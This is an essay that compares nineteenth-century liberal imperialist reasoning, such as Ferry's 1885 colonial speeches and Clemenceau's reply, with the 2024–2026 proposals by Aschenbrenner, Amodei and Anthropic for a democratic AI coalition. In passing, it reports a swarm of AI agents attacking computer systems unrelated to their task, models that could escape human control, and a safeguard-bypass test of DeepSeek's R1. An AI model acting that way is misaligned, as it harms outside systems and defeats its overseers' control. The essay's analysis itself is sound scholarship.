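# Civilizing-mission reasoning in proposals for a democratic AI coalition

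## What a civilizing mission was and how to compare arguments with it

Since 2024, several influential writers and companies have proposed that a coalition of democracies should lead in advanced artificial intelligence, keep key inputs from its adversaries, and share the benefits more widely over time. Critics think these proposals use the same reasoning that nineteenth-century liberals used to justify empire. Does the case for a democratic AI coalition have the same structure as the liberal case for empire, and would it matter if it did?

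The older case rested on the idea of a civilizing mission, the claim that a more advanced society may, or must, rule or direct another to improve it. In *Europe, the "West" and the Civilizing Mission* (2006), the historian Jürgen Osterhammel defined it as a belief that includes a "self-proclaimed right and duty" to introduce one's own norms and institutions to other peoples, and a firm conviction that one's own way of life is superior. "Self-proclaimed" is important because the civilizer decides who needs civilizing and usually also judges their progress.

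Civilizing missions and empires often went together, but either could exist without the other. Lord Cromer, who dominated Egypt on Britain's behalf from 1882 to 1907, wanted order, tax revenue and exports, and on Osterhammel's account did not intend to uplift anyone. Imperial Japan and fascist Italy ruled as self-styled master races. Japan in the 1870s had a civilizing mission without an empire behind it. Its leaders copied Europe without being forced to by any Western government, and more than half of them went abroad to study the West at first hand. Critics who find a civilizing mission in the AI proposals would therefore still need to show that the proposals are imperial, and advocates cannot rule out a civilizing mission just by showing that nobody will annex anything.

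Liberal imperialism is the defence of empire on liberal grounds such as progress, good government, free trade and eventual self-rule. Liberals hold that all people share a capacity for reason and self-government, so their defence of empire seems contradictory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Colonialism* cites the political theorist Uday Mehta's explanation that liberals combined this universal principle with a theory of history. In that theory, societies progress from hunting to herding to farming to commerce, and the capacity for self-government emerges only at a certain stage. A liberal could therefore believe in freedom for everyone and still postpone it for most of the world, as John Stuart Mill did with his exception for "barbarians".

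Many liberals rejected this inference. Adam Smith opposed empire because it distorted markets and burdened taxpayers, and Kant and Diderot denied that Europeans had any obligation to civilize the rest of the world. In his December 1885 speech *Contre la colonisation au Tonkin*, the French liberal Frédéric Passy opposed funding the wars in Tonkin (now northern Vietnam) and Madagascar. Comparing a modern argument with liberal imperialism therefore concerns one disputed use of liberal premises and doesn't fault the argument for being liberal.

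### Empire, hegemony and alliance

The political scientist Michael Doyle's *Empires* (1986) defines empire as a system of interaction between two political entities in which the dominant one, the metropole, controls the internal and external policy of the subordinate one, the periphery. This is stricter than the common use of "empire" for almost any large inequality of power, which is too loose for a comparison to prove much. Doyle calls what the metropole controls "effective sovereignty", which depends on who in fact decides rather than on flags and treaties. In another passage, quoted in the reading notes on Wikisum, Doyle adds that the relationship may be "formal or informal" and that political collaboration can produce it as well as force.

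Doyle carefully distinguished empire from other kinds of inequality between states. His distinctions are below, along with the ordinary meaning of alliance.

| Relationship | Domestic policy of the weaker state | Foreign policy of the weaker state | Its legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal empire | The metropole decides | The metropole decides | Under annexation or direct administration |
| Informal empire | The metropole decides in effect | The metropole decides in effect | Independent in name |
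| Hegemony | The state itself decides, wholly or mostly | The leading state decides much or all of it | Independent |
| Dependence | The state itself decides, within limited outside constraints | The state itself decides, under indirect pressure | Independent |
| Alliance | The state itself decides | The state itself decides, and cooperates with others on security | Independent |

Real cases can move between the rows. A state may enter an alliance freely and find some years later that it can no longer refuse its partner anything important. The cooperation of local rulers doesn't prove that a relationship is not imperial, because empires needed it too. The article *Informal Empire* credits the historian Ronald Robinson with the concept of collaboration, in which local partners made both formal and informal empire workable. Another test is how the bargains are structured. *What's at Stake in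 the American Empire Debate* argues that empires rule through intermediaries and have distinctive contractual relations with their peripheries, so that divide and rule replaces the balance of power. By that measure, a coalition whose members all agree to the same rules and can act together looks less imperial than one whose leader strikes a separate deal with each member, even if each deal is generous.

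### The argument in five steps

The liberal case for empire came in many versions. Its common core, put as briefly as possible, is this:

1. We are more advanced in a respect that matters.
2. Our lead will benefit others.
3. If we hold back, someone worse will act.
4. Our authority is temporary.
5. So we may decide for them.

Few imperialists stated every step of this reconstruction, but Jules Ferry stated most of them in a speech to the Chamber of Deputies on 28 July 1885. Ferry, a French republican, had lost the premiership that March and spoke as an ordinary deputy. The Chamber was debating extraordinary credits for an expedition to Madagascar, where France was trying to impose a protectorate. In the speech, now known as *Les fondements de la politique coloniale*, he sorted the case for expansion into economic ideas, ideas of civilization, and political and patriotic ideas. On the economic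 side, he said openly that French industry needed outlets, that Germany was surrounding itself with tariff barriers, and that the United States had turned protectionist "à outrance" (to the utmost).

For the first step, Ferry used the vocabulary of race. He told the deputies that superior races have a right with regard to inferior races because they also have a duty to civilize them. That duty is hard to reconcile with a ranking of races. Osterhammel holds that a civilizing mission presupposes trust in the other's capacity to learn, and that biological racism therefore rules it out. A duty to civilize "inferior" people makes sense only if they can become civilized, in which case their inferiority is temporary. The more careful liberal version avoided this problem by ranking stages of development, which a society can leave behind, instead of races.

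Ferry supported the second step with examples. He asked whether anyone could deny that North Africa had more justice and more material and moral order than before the French conquest, or that India had infinitely more justice and order than before the English one. He said French and British protectorates would fight the slave trade, as the recent Berlin conference obliged them to. He conceded that the Spaniards who brought slavery to Central America had failed in their duty as men of a superior race, but maintained that the Europeans of his own day fulfilled it with generosity and honesty. He thus admitted that earlier holders of the same belief had done great harm, but exempted the present holders on their own word. Georges Clemenceau, a deputy of the radical left and later prime minister, called out that the claim about India was "very doubtful". Another deputy, Georges Périn, told Ferry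 to remember Burke, who had denounced British misgovernment in India a century earlier.

*Quand Jules Ferry et Clemenceau s'opposaient sur la question coloniale* (Histoire coloniale et postcoloniale, 2003) reproduces a series of questions in which Ferry takes the third step. France had lost a war to Germany in 1870–71, and some deputies wanted it to gather its strength at home. Ferry asked whether they would then let others settle in Tunisia, police the mouth of the Red River, and fight over equatorial Africa. He argued that a great nation that abstained would abdicate and sink from the first rank to the third or fourth.

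An argument from a worse rival can mean that the rival would be worse for the people whose fate is in question, or only that it would be worse for the speaker, and speakers move easily from one meaning to the other. Ferry's rivals threatened France's rank, and his argument did not depend on their being crueller masters than the French. In the same speech, he called it good fortune for the peoples of equatorial Africa to fall under the protectorate of the French nation "or of the English nation". If British rule was as good for them as French rule, they would have lost nothing by French abstention, so the third step gives no reason for French rule that an African would have had to accept.

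The fourth step has clearer sources elsewhere in the tradition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the civilizing mission as an argument for a temporary period of dependence or tutelage, after which a society could sustain liberal institutions and govern itself. Mill, who spent his career in the East India Company, openly called such government despotic and defended it as a means to improvement and eventually to self-rule. The promise of self-rule turns a permanent inequality into a temporary one, which a liberal can accept. It also raises the problem of when the tutelage should end. As Osterhammel observes, a successful mission makes itself obsolete, and by the mid-1930s the main thing holding back Indian political culture was the continuing presence of the British, who left in 1947.

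The fifth step raises the question of consent, which Camille Pelletan, another deputy of the left, had already raised. By Ferry's own account to the Chamber, Pelletan had asked what sort of civilization arrives by cannon fire, whether these peoples were not masters in their own home, and whether they had called for the French. Ferry did not reply that they had. According to a University of Geneva collection of extracts from Ferry and Clemenceau, he defied Pelletan to defend to the end a thesis that rested on the equality, liberty and independence of inferior races. Ferry thus met the demand for consent by returning to the first step and denying that these peoples had the standing to give or refuse it.

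Ferry also explained what would follow if the local people resisted. His opponents admired the explorer Pierre de Brazza, who had won influence in equatorial Africa without using force. In the passage that Histoire coloniale et postcoloniale prints, Ferry imagined the local population one day attacking Brazza's settlements. The French, he said, would resist by force, as all civilized peoples do, and would be obliged, for their own security, to impose a protectorate on "these rebellious peoples". The word "rebellious" presupposes an authority that the protectorate had yet to create. Nothing the local people do can count against the mission under this reasoning, because it treats their acceptance as confirmation and their refusal as a reason to enlarge the mission.

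The fifth step does not follow from the first four, even if all four are true. A surgeon may know far more than a patient, be right that an operation would help, be right that the only other surgeon in town is dangerously incompetent, and promise to stop as soon as the patient is well. The surgeon still may not operate on a competent adult who says no. The liberal imperialist needs a further premise, that the people concerned cannot judge for themselves. The first step supplies that premise only if "more advanced" already means "fit to decide for others". Much of the argument's force came from using "more advanced" in both this sense and its ordinary one.

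### Clemenceau's reply

Clemenceau answered on 30 July in a speech that was indignant but also made a serious argument. He began with the first step, the ranking. German scholars, he said, had demonstrated scientifically that France was bound to lose the war of 1870 because the French were a race inferior to the Germans. Since then, he had looked twice before calling any man or civilization inferior. His irony made the point that people who draw up such rankings tend to put themselves at the top, as the French had recently learned when others ranked them lower.

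Clemenceau answered the claim of benefit by pointing to the bloodshed of conquest, the weak left at the mercy of the victor, and the alcohol and opium that Europeans brought with them. His most useful argument here grants Ferry that Europe was ahead in science and in the power that science gives, but denies that being ahead amounts to a right. In the text that Histoire coloniale et postcoloniale prints, he called the proposed conquest the abuse of the power that "scientific civilization" has over "rudimentary civilizations", and said that to speak of civilization in such a case was to add hypocrisy to violence. He also accepted that there is a struggle for life between nations and called it a necessity, but one that they must contain within justice and law as they become more civilized.

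The Chamber was not persuaded. The Spectator reported on 1 August that it had voted the Madagascar credit by 291 to 142.

### What a structural comparison can prove

Scholars have long compared civilizing missions with projects that came after the colonial empires. The essay *Empire & 'civilizing' missions, past & present* compares them with American development policy and nation building. The volume *Civilizing Missions in the Twentieth Century* describes how elites in an increasingly anti-imperialist culture recast the improvement of "inferior" societies as modernization or the spread of democracy. These precedents do not show that any particular comparison is sound. Doyle warned that broad analogies can produce "illusory similarities as readily as illusory differences", and the warning applies to both sides of the dispute over AI.

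Sharing the form of a civilizing mission does not refute an argument. The occupation of Germany and Japan after 1945 fits the five steps rather well. The victors thought their institutions better, expected the defeated to gain from them, had a rival in the Soviet Union, meant to leave, and in the meantime made many decisions for the people they occupied. Osterhammel counts both occupations as civilizing projects of the greatest magnitude and does not consider them failures. He adds that democratically minded Germans and Japanese did much of the work themselves. If the form alone made such projects fail, both occupations should have failed as France's mission in Madagascar did, which led to annexation in 1896.

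The historical record supports a more modest argument. Osterhammel judges that societies which civilized themselves did best, that the record of civilizing others is "much bleaker", and that such missions were often a cynical pretext for taking people's possessions or lives. He does not conclude that they are always illegitimate. This is a historian's judgement over many cases, not a count, and it supports suspicion of a new case more than a verdict on it. The more closely the new case resembles the old ones, the more suspicion is warranted. Many of the worst cases involved soldiers and governors on other people's land, so their record is weaker evidence against an arrangement that has neither.

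The comparison can shift the burden of proof for individual steps in an argument. If a critic shows that the old argument failed at a particular step and identifies the reason, anyone who now relies on the same step owes an explanation of why that reason no longer holds. The critic first has to find the step in the new argument as its advocates state it, and say whether the old argument failed because a premise was false or because the conclusion did not follow. This distinction matters because evidence about benefits can answer the objection that the claimed benefits were false, but not the objection that nobody asked the people concerned.

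Osterhammel's own example of a modern "standard of civilization" illustrates the difficulty. The European Union gave Turkey a detailed list of entry requirements, which he found uncannily similar to Victorian Britain's demands that Brazil and Morocco change their marriage and inheritance laws. The likeness is real, and it is fair to ask who wrote the list and whether Turkey had any say in it. But Turkey had applied to join, could withdraw, and as a member would have had a vote on the rules for the next applicant. It is debatable whether these differences are enough to distinguish the EU's requirements from the Victorian demands, but the argument should be about them.

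A fair comparison with the AI proposals might focus on who decides when a promise must be kept. Imperial governments promised self-rule but decided for themselves when their subjects were ready for it, which allowed them to put it off for generations. Advocates of a democratic coalition promise to share the benefits of AI more widely later. Who decides when that time has come, and what can an outsider do if the leading states keep postponing it? An advocate can answer with a date, a binding rule or an outside judge, and if the answer is good, the objection fails.

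Ferry said that others would take Tunisia if France did not, and the coalition's advocates say that autocracies will lead in AI if democracies do not. It would be unfair to conclude from this similarity that the advocates are colonialists. The similarity is not evidence for or against their warning, and people have given the same warning when urging a country to arm against an invader. Anyone who reasons this way also skips the fifth step, because they haven't checked whether the coalition would decide anything for anyone outside it.

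## The case for a coalition of democracies

Advocates of a democratic coalition expect AI to become, within a few years, so useful for weapons, intelligence work and research that a country without it could not defend itself against a country that had it. If they are right, it matters a great deal which governments develop it first. The best-known statements of the case come from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Amodei has restated and changed his version several times since 2024, so this section takes the texts in order.

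### Aschenbrenner and the margin for safety

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on the future of AI. In "The Free World Must Prevail", he argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would give a decisive military advantage to whoever led in it. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition lost about 300 soldiers and Iraq lost tens of thousands. The coalition's sensors and guided munitions were much better than Iraq's, but not unfathomably so. Aschenbrenner expects AI systems that do research to compress decades of military progress into a few years, so a lead of a year or two could be as decisive as the coalition's technological lead. He thinks the leader might even be able to find and destroy a rival's nuclear submarines, which would undo nuclear deterrence.

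He did not think the United States would keep its lead by default. China could build power stations and chip factories quickly, and it could steal what it lacked because American laboratories guarded their secrets badly.

Aschenbrenner feared what a dictator could do at home as much as abroad. Robotic police would never refuse an order, and AI systems could check every citizen for signs of dissent, so coups and uprisings might become impossible. He wrote that he believed in freedom and democracy because he didn't know what the right values were, and a free society leaves people room to find out. This argument doesn't rest on the superiority of Western values, and someone could accept it without ranking any society above another.

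A lead would also give the United States more time to make AI safe. Aschenbrenner expected the hardest safety problems to come during an "intelligence explosion", a short period in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. He argued that with a lead of two months, the United States would race through that period for fear of China, regardless of warning signs. With two years, it could "cash in" part of the lead and take the time to get things right. On his account, the danger comes from a close race and a larger lead would reduce it, whereas people often worry that competing with China conflicts with being careful.

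He proposed a coalition in two tiers. The inner tier would develop superintelligence together, on the model of the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. He wanted Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO allies in this tier, partly because they hold much of the supply chain and partly because partners would check how the United States used its power. The coalition would then offer a wider group of countries, autocracies included, the peaceful benefits of the technology and a promise not to attack them with it. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he would also offer China a deal, with a guarantee of non-interference in its affairs.

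### The entente strategy

Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace", published in October 2024, is mostly about what AI could do for health, poverty and mental illness. A few paragraphs on geopolitics describe an "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming RAND paper. Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for powerful AI, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. He defined powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies.

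With military superiority as the stick, the coalition would offer the benefits of powerful AI as the carrot, sharing them with more and more countries in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. Amodei compared this loosely to Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the worst adversaries would become isolated. Eventually they would be better off taking the same bargain, giving up the competition in return for all the benefits and not having to fight a stronger enemy.

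If the rest of the essay is right, the benefits on offer are enormous. Amodei thought AI might compress fifty to a hundred years of biomedical progress into five or ten, and he suggested 20 percent annual growth in the developing world as a goal. A government that rejected the bargain would be refusing these benefits on behalf of its people, so he could reasonably hope that most governments would accept voluntarily.

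He was less confident about politics than about medicine. He saw no strong reason to think that AI would inherently favour democracy and peace, since it can help either side in a conflict. He therefore wanted democracies to have the upper hand when it arrived. Even a temporary lead might be enough, if they could turn it into a lasting one. The best outcome would be an "eternal 1991", with liberal democracy as dominant as it looked when the Soviet Union fell.

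### Tyranny, and limits on the democracies

Amodei's 2024 essay barely covered what democracies might do with the power his proposal would give them. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he treated this as one of the main risks. He asked readers to imagine that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appeared somewhere in the world around 2027, and to consider what a national security adviser should fear. One of his five answers was that a dictator or a rogue company might use this "country of geniuses" to dominate the world. He had in mind autonomous weapons, surveillance that could interpret everything a population says or writes, propaganda tailored to each person, and strategic advice better than any general's.

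Amodei ranked the actors he worried about and put the Chinese Communist Party first, because it combines strong AI with an existing surveillance state. Democracies came second, and AI companies were also on the list. He wanted democracies to use AI for their defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. That ruled out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He was more willing to allow autonomous weapons, under strict control, since a democracy might need them against an invader. The technology news site SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted his summary that there must be "accountability, norms, and guardrails for everyone" even as good actors gain the means to check bad ones.

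He still opposed selling chips to China. He estimated that China was several years behind the United States in making frontier chips in quantity, and that powerful AI would very likely arrive within those years. The plan requires China to be behind only during that period.

In 2024 Amodei mostly assumed that democracies would use their lead well. His January essay makes the case for that lead depend on their good conduct, because a democracy that used AI against its own citizens would lose much of its claim to be the safer holder of that power.

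### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, narrows the subject to the United States and China and describes two scenarios. In the first, Washington has tightened and enforced its export controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. When an American laboratory makes a leap in 2028, China does not match it until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Washington has not done so, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Cheap Chinese systems in Huawei and Alibaba data centres have spread worldwide, especially in poorer countries.

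Anthropic asks for three policies to bring about the first scenario. One is to close the gaps in the export controls, namely smuggled chips, rented access to foreign data centres, and chipmaking equipment. Another is to stop "distillation attacks", in which Chinese laboratories open thousands of fraudulent accounts and train their own models on the answers from American ones. The last is to promote exports of American AI, so that other countries don't come to depend on Chinese systems.

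The case for restricting China's access to chips rests on a large gap in computing power. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that stronger restrictions would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Yet it puts the American lead in models at "at least several months", which is less than one might expect from such an advantage in chips. Anthropic says smuggling, offshore data centres and distillation have kept China close. If so, enforcement could lengthen the lead considerably. It would lengthen the lead by less if Chinese researchers are instead getting more out of each chip. Anthropic responds that researchers also need computing power to discover better methods, so a shortage of chips would eventually slow those discoveries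 too.

Anthropic also makes Aschenbrenner's point about safety, with some evidence. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test that used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. These numbers are good evidence about misuse, but weaker evidence about whether Chinese engineers would lose control of a much more powerful system, which is the danger that a margin of time is mainly supposed to reduce. Anthropic's more general argument, which does not depend on Chinese carelessness, is that in a close race companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models early and their governments would hesitate to regulate them.

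Anthropic says its quarrel is with authoritarian governments, not the Chinese people. It warns that if such regimes set the AI frontier, things are less likely to go well "for those regimes' own citizens or anyone else". As stated, the argument is that the rival would be worse for everybody, which is more than Ferry claimed about Britain. The company supports safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks they are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. It doesn't expect anyone to win outright, and describes a continuing contest over who shapes the rules and norms for AI.

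### The six goals of June 2026

The most detailed description of the coalition is in the fifth section of Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He imagines a virtual country of 100 million geniuses that could assign 10 million to military strategy, another 10 million to making drones, and so on. A nation three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He therefore objects to treating AI as a branch of trade policy aimed at spreading one's own technology around the world. A month earlier, his company had asked Washington to promote such exports, though for a strategic reason.

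He writes that democracies should form a global coalition to build AI "according to their common values". He says they should draw in the rest of the world by making membership increasingly attractive and by making it "less and less attractive to be outside it". He then lists six goals.

The first goal is to manage the supply chain. Members would freely share chips and the machines that make them, and would work together to deny both to adversaries, building on American controls and two bills then before Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH. In his general description, the coalition denies the supply chain to "those outside it", but under this goal it denies it to "adversaries". A country like Indonesia could easily be outside the coalition without being an adversary, in which case it could buy chips under the second wording but not the first.

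The second goal is to coordinate on AI's risks. Amodei proposes that the United States require outside testing of whether the largest models could aid cyberattacks or the making of biological weapons, escape human control, or automate research that could bring on the other dangers sooner. The government could block a model that failed. If coalition members adopted compatible rules, companies could comply more easily and regulators could learn from one another. Police and intelligence services would also work together against threats such as terrorists trying to design a biological weapon with AI.

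Third, members would use trade and regulatory policy to share AI's economic gains within the coalition. They could also align their rules for approving medicines so that AI-designed drugs reach patients sooner. Amodei adds that coordination could help bring the benefits to developing countries, but he does not say whether those countries would have to join the coalition first.

The fourth goal is mutual defence, with members sharing intelligence and together producing enough drones, cyberdefences and classified computing power. The sixth is macroeconomic cooperation, because unemployment crises can spread across borders and governments may need to coordinate their support for people who lose their jobs.

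The fifth goal, the rejection of AI-powered repression, reaches furthest into a member's domestic affairs. Members "should have to reject" the kind of tyranny he described in January, and they must have safeguards similar to those he wants for the United States. He would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons there and stop the government from buying bulk data about citizens that it could not otherwise collect. Anyone facing adverse government action would have a right to AI advice as good as the government's own. He also wants checks on companies, and cites the East India Company as an example of how a firm can capture a state or come to resemble one.

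Amodei's aim is to make membership as attractive as possible, "and the costs of remaining outside it clear". In the next sentence he describes the members as sovereign states that coordinate, each "retaining full authority over its own affairs". Advocates can reconcile these statements by thinking of the coalition as a treaty. A state that signs a treaty chooses to accept limits on what it may do, as states did when they joined NATO and the European Union. Amodei leaves out some things a treaty would have to settle, such as who judges whether an applicant meets the standards, how members vote and how they leave.

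The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and gradually admit countries that are "less naturally aligned" but ready to meet its standards. For these later entrants, what a government does with AI seems to matter more than whether it holds elections. Amodei hopes the entire world will eventually join. If it doesn't, he wants the democracies to be able to "contain and outcompete" the regimes that stay committed to repression.

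### Slowing down without losing the lead

In January Amodei rejected stopping or even substantially slowing AI, arguing that authoritarian countries would carry on. By September he had changed his mind about slowing, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI was now doing much of the work of building the next generation of AI, and progress had accelerated sharply since the summer. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, without halting training, and thought that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

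His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with help from their governments where the law is an obstacle. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to bring authoritarian governments into the effort, "to the extent this is possible", while keeping in mind how hard it is to verify their compliance. The steps need not come strictly in that order.

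According to Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Amodei's essay argued that any slowdown among the democracies should be "limited by the lead" that their companies have over authoritarian regimes, because Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed any further. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes his argument that this would be a disaster. The Chinese projects would run the safety risks that American companies were working to prevent, and even if they avoided those dangers, they could "militarily dominate democracies".

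Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China advanced chips or chipmaking equipment, to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad, and to act against distillation. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), published in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reports his prediction that these measures could widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years.

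The export controls now serve to provide the lead that a slowdown would use up. In May, Anthropic had put the lead at several months or more, and Amodei wanted an extra year or two. Unless China slows down as well, the lead has to grow before democracies can safely slow by that much. Aschenbrenner had also proposed using a lead to slow down, but he wanted to keep that option in reserve for an emergency, while Amodei had concluded that the time to use it had come.

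The proposals' treatment of authoritarian governments has changed, but only modestly. In 2024 the adversaries' role was to give up competing. In May 2026 the aim was to talk to them about safety, preferably with a large lead in AI. In September coordination with them became one of the plan's three steps, and Global Times reports that Amodei acknowledged that pacing AI globally will require cooperation with China. He remained cautious about what cooperation could achieve. According to Shultz's account of a CBS interview soon afterwards, the only agreement he was willing to call likely was a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons.

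In November, Amodei restated the third step in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) as seeking coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Most of the essay concerns American legislation, and Lifland remarks in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that it rarely mentions international coordination.

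### The shared argument

Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Anthropic agree on enough that one can write down a common argument, though none of them sets it out in quite this form.

1. Powerful AI will probably arrive within a few years, and it will give whoever leads in it a decisive military and economic advantage.
2. An autocracy with that advantage could dominate other countries and make its own rule permanent.
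3. China's government is close enough to get there first, and it won't stop just because the democracies do.
4. Democracies are safer holders of this power, provided that they accept limits on how they use it.
5. A clear lead gives them time to make AI safe and a stronger position from which to negotiate.
6. They control the chips and equipment that the lead depends on, and can withhold them.
7. The benefits of AI are so large that most other countries will want to join a coalition that shares them.
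8. So the democracies should form a coalition that keeps the lead, denies key inputs to its adversaries, and offers the benefits to states that accept its terms.

The first three premises support not falling behind, but alone they would justify little more than a national defence programme. The fifth explains why the advocates want a lead rather than parity. The seventh gives other countries their own reason to take part, which turns a plan for supremacy into a plan for a coalition.

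Advocates can defend the fourth premise without claiming that democratic peoples are wiser or more civilized than others, because courts, elections and a free press make abuses of power easier to discover and reverse. Amodei's insistence on new legal safeguards makes most sense if the premise is read this way. The conclusion doesn't give the coalition a right to govern any country outside it, although Anthropic does expect the leading states to shape norms that outsiders would have to live with.

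Aschenbrenner and Amodei disagree about who should build the technology. Aschenbrenner expects and wants the American government to take charge of a national project. Amodei thinks that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control, so he leaves development with private companies and wants checks on both.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei also ask for different things in return for the benefits. Aschenbrenner's wider group of countries would have to give up building superintelligence but could keep their political systems. Amodei asked countries to support the promotion of democracy in 2024, and to meet the coalition's standards, including the one on repression, in 2026. An autocrat who wanted to stay in power would find Aschenbrenner's terms much easier to accept. A government that wanted its own frontier AI industry might prefer Amodei's, which do not require members to give one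 up.

The role of allies also varies. In Amodei's June essay, they are members who receive chips freely and help defend one another. In the good scenario of Anthropic's May paper, every frontier laboratory is American, and the allies mostly supply chip technology, buy American AI and support American leadership.

### What governments had adopted by late 2026

Governments had gone furthest in denying inputs to China. The United States had restricted sales of the best chips and chipmaking equipment under three successive administrations, as Anthropic notes with approval. But around the end of 2025, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to Chinese customers, with the American government taking 25 percent of the revenue. SiliconANGLE reported from Davos in January that Amodei called this a "major mistake".

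Other gaps remained in the spring. American export law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use, so Chinese companies could still rent them in Southeast Asian data centres. The White House had published a memo on distillation, and a House committee had unanimously approved a bill on it. In September Amodei was still asking for action on both remote use and distillation.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had also made exporting American AI an official aim, and the administration had gathered partners in Pax Silica, a supply-chain initiative that began in December 2025. Neither the plan nor the initiative contains anything like Amodei's fifth goal, under which members must adopt safeguards against AI-powered repression at home.

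The United States had begun talks with China. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported for Reuters from the May summit in Beijing that the two governments would set up a protocol to keep terrorists and other non-state actors from exploiting the strongest models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead, which is also the advocates' fifth premise. After a state visit in September, the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei applauded them. He also welcomed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence for recommending something like his embedded evaluators across the American industry. But a hotline does not limit how fast either country develops AI, and without such a limit the democracies could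 still slow down only by as much as they were ahead.

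## The case that the proposals repeat the reasoning of empire

The advocates describe a coalition that countries would join because it was good for them. Many nineteenth-century liberals also believed that empire was good for the people under it. The political theorists Uday Mehta, Jennifer Pitts and Karuna Mantena have tried to explain how believers in freedom came to think so. They disagree with one another and were not writing about AI, but a critic of the coalition could build most of the case against it from their work.

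### Mehta on unfamiliar societies

Mehta (1999), in *Liberalism and Empire*, argues that the defence of empire grew out of liberal assumptions about reason and progress. In a passage that the Theopolis Institute's *Liberalism and Empire* (2018) reproduces, Mehta says that liberals such as Mill endorsed the empire "on account of their reforming schemes". They wanted to improve India, and ruling it gave them the means to do so.

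On Mehta's account, British liberals were certain that India needed improving because they applied a universal theory to a society they didn't know. A British liberal of the 1830s usually placed India on a scale he already had, with Britain near the top, and counted whatever was unfamiliar as backward. He could have asked instead whether Indian institutions served purposes he had not thought of. Stuenkel (2013), reviewing Mehta's book, notes how often these writers used the metaphor of childhood. The metaphor matters because nobody asks for a child's consent to be educated, and a child's protests don't show that the education is wrong. According to Mehta, Locke made the metaphor possible by making political inclusion depend on a capacity to reason.

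Amodei's 2024 essay contains a scale of this kind. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) quotes a passage in which he wrote that simple moral intuitions lead eventually to democracy and Enlightenment values. He thought that "this is where humanity was already headed" and that AI could get us there faster. On this view, a country without those values is late rather than in disagreement. In his June 2026 essay, he expects "less naturally aligned" countries to join the coalition later, and he proposes to overcome reluctance by making it less attractive to stay outside. This scheme has no obvious place for a democracy that understands the offer and has good reasons to decline.

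Stuenkel observed that the mostly American proponents of a "League of Democracies", an earlier plan for a coalition of democracies, often had no idea why Brazil and India were so reluctant to support it. He was applying Mehta's argument to that plan eleven years before Amodei proposed a democratic coalition for AI.

The argument fits Aschenbrenner less well. He favoured free societies because he did not know what the right values were, and his offer to other countries left their political systems alone.

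Mehta may also blame liberalism for too much. Stuenkel points out that Marx, who was not a liberal, thought India needed foreign conquest to change, and that Indian independence movements drew on Woodrow Wilson's liberal rhetoric of self-determination. The political theorist Sankar Muthu, whom Glenn quotes in *Liberalism*, sees "no necessary connection between liberalism and empire".

### Pitts on the loss of restraint

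Pitts, in *A Turn to Empire* (2005), agrees with Muthu. In the late eighteenth century, Adam Smith, Edmund Burke and Jeremy Bentham all attacked European empires as unjust, and as disastrous for the conquerors too. By the middle of the nineteenth century, Mill and Alexis de Tocqueville were vigorously supporting the conquest of non-European peoples. Pagden (2006), reviewing the book, says this change took less than half a century.

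Smith is the most instructive of the early critics because he too believed that societies pass through stages and that commercial Europe had reached the last one. His opposition to empire shows that a theory of stages is not enough to make a liberal an imperialist. According to Forman-Barzilai's review of *A Turn to Empire* (2007), Pitts shows that Smith regarded most practices, including European ones, as rational adaptations to circumstances, so reaching a later stage was not evidence of a society's moral worth. Pitts thinks liberals became more confident after Smith. Their theories of progress became more triumphalist and less tolerant of difference, and they lost their earlier restraint.

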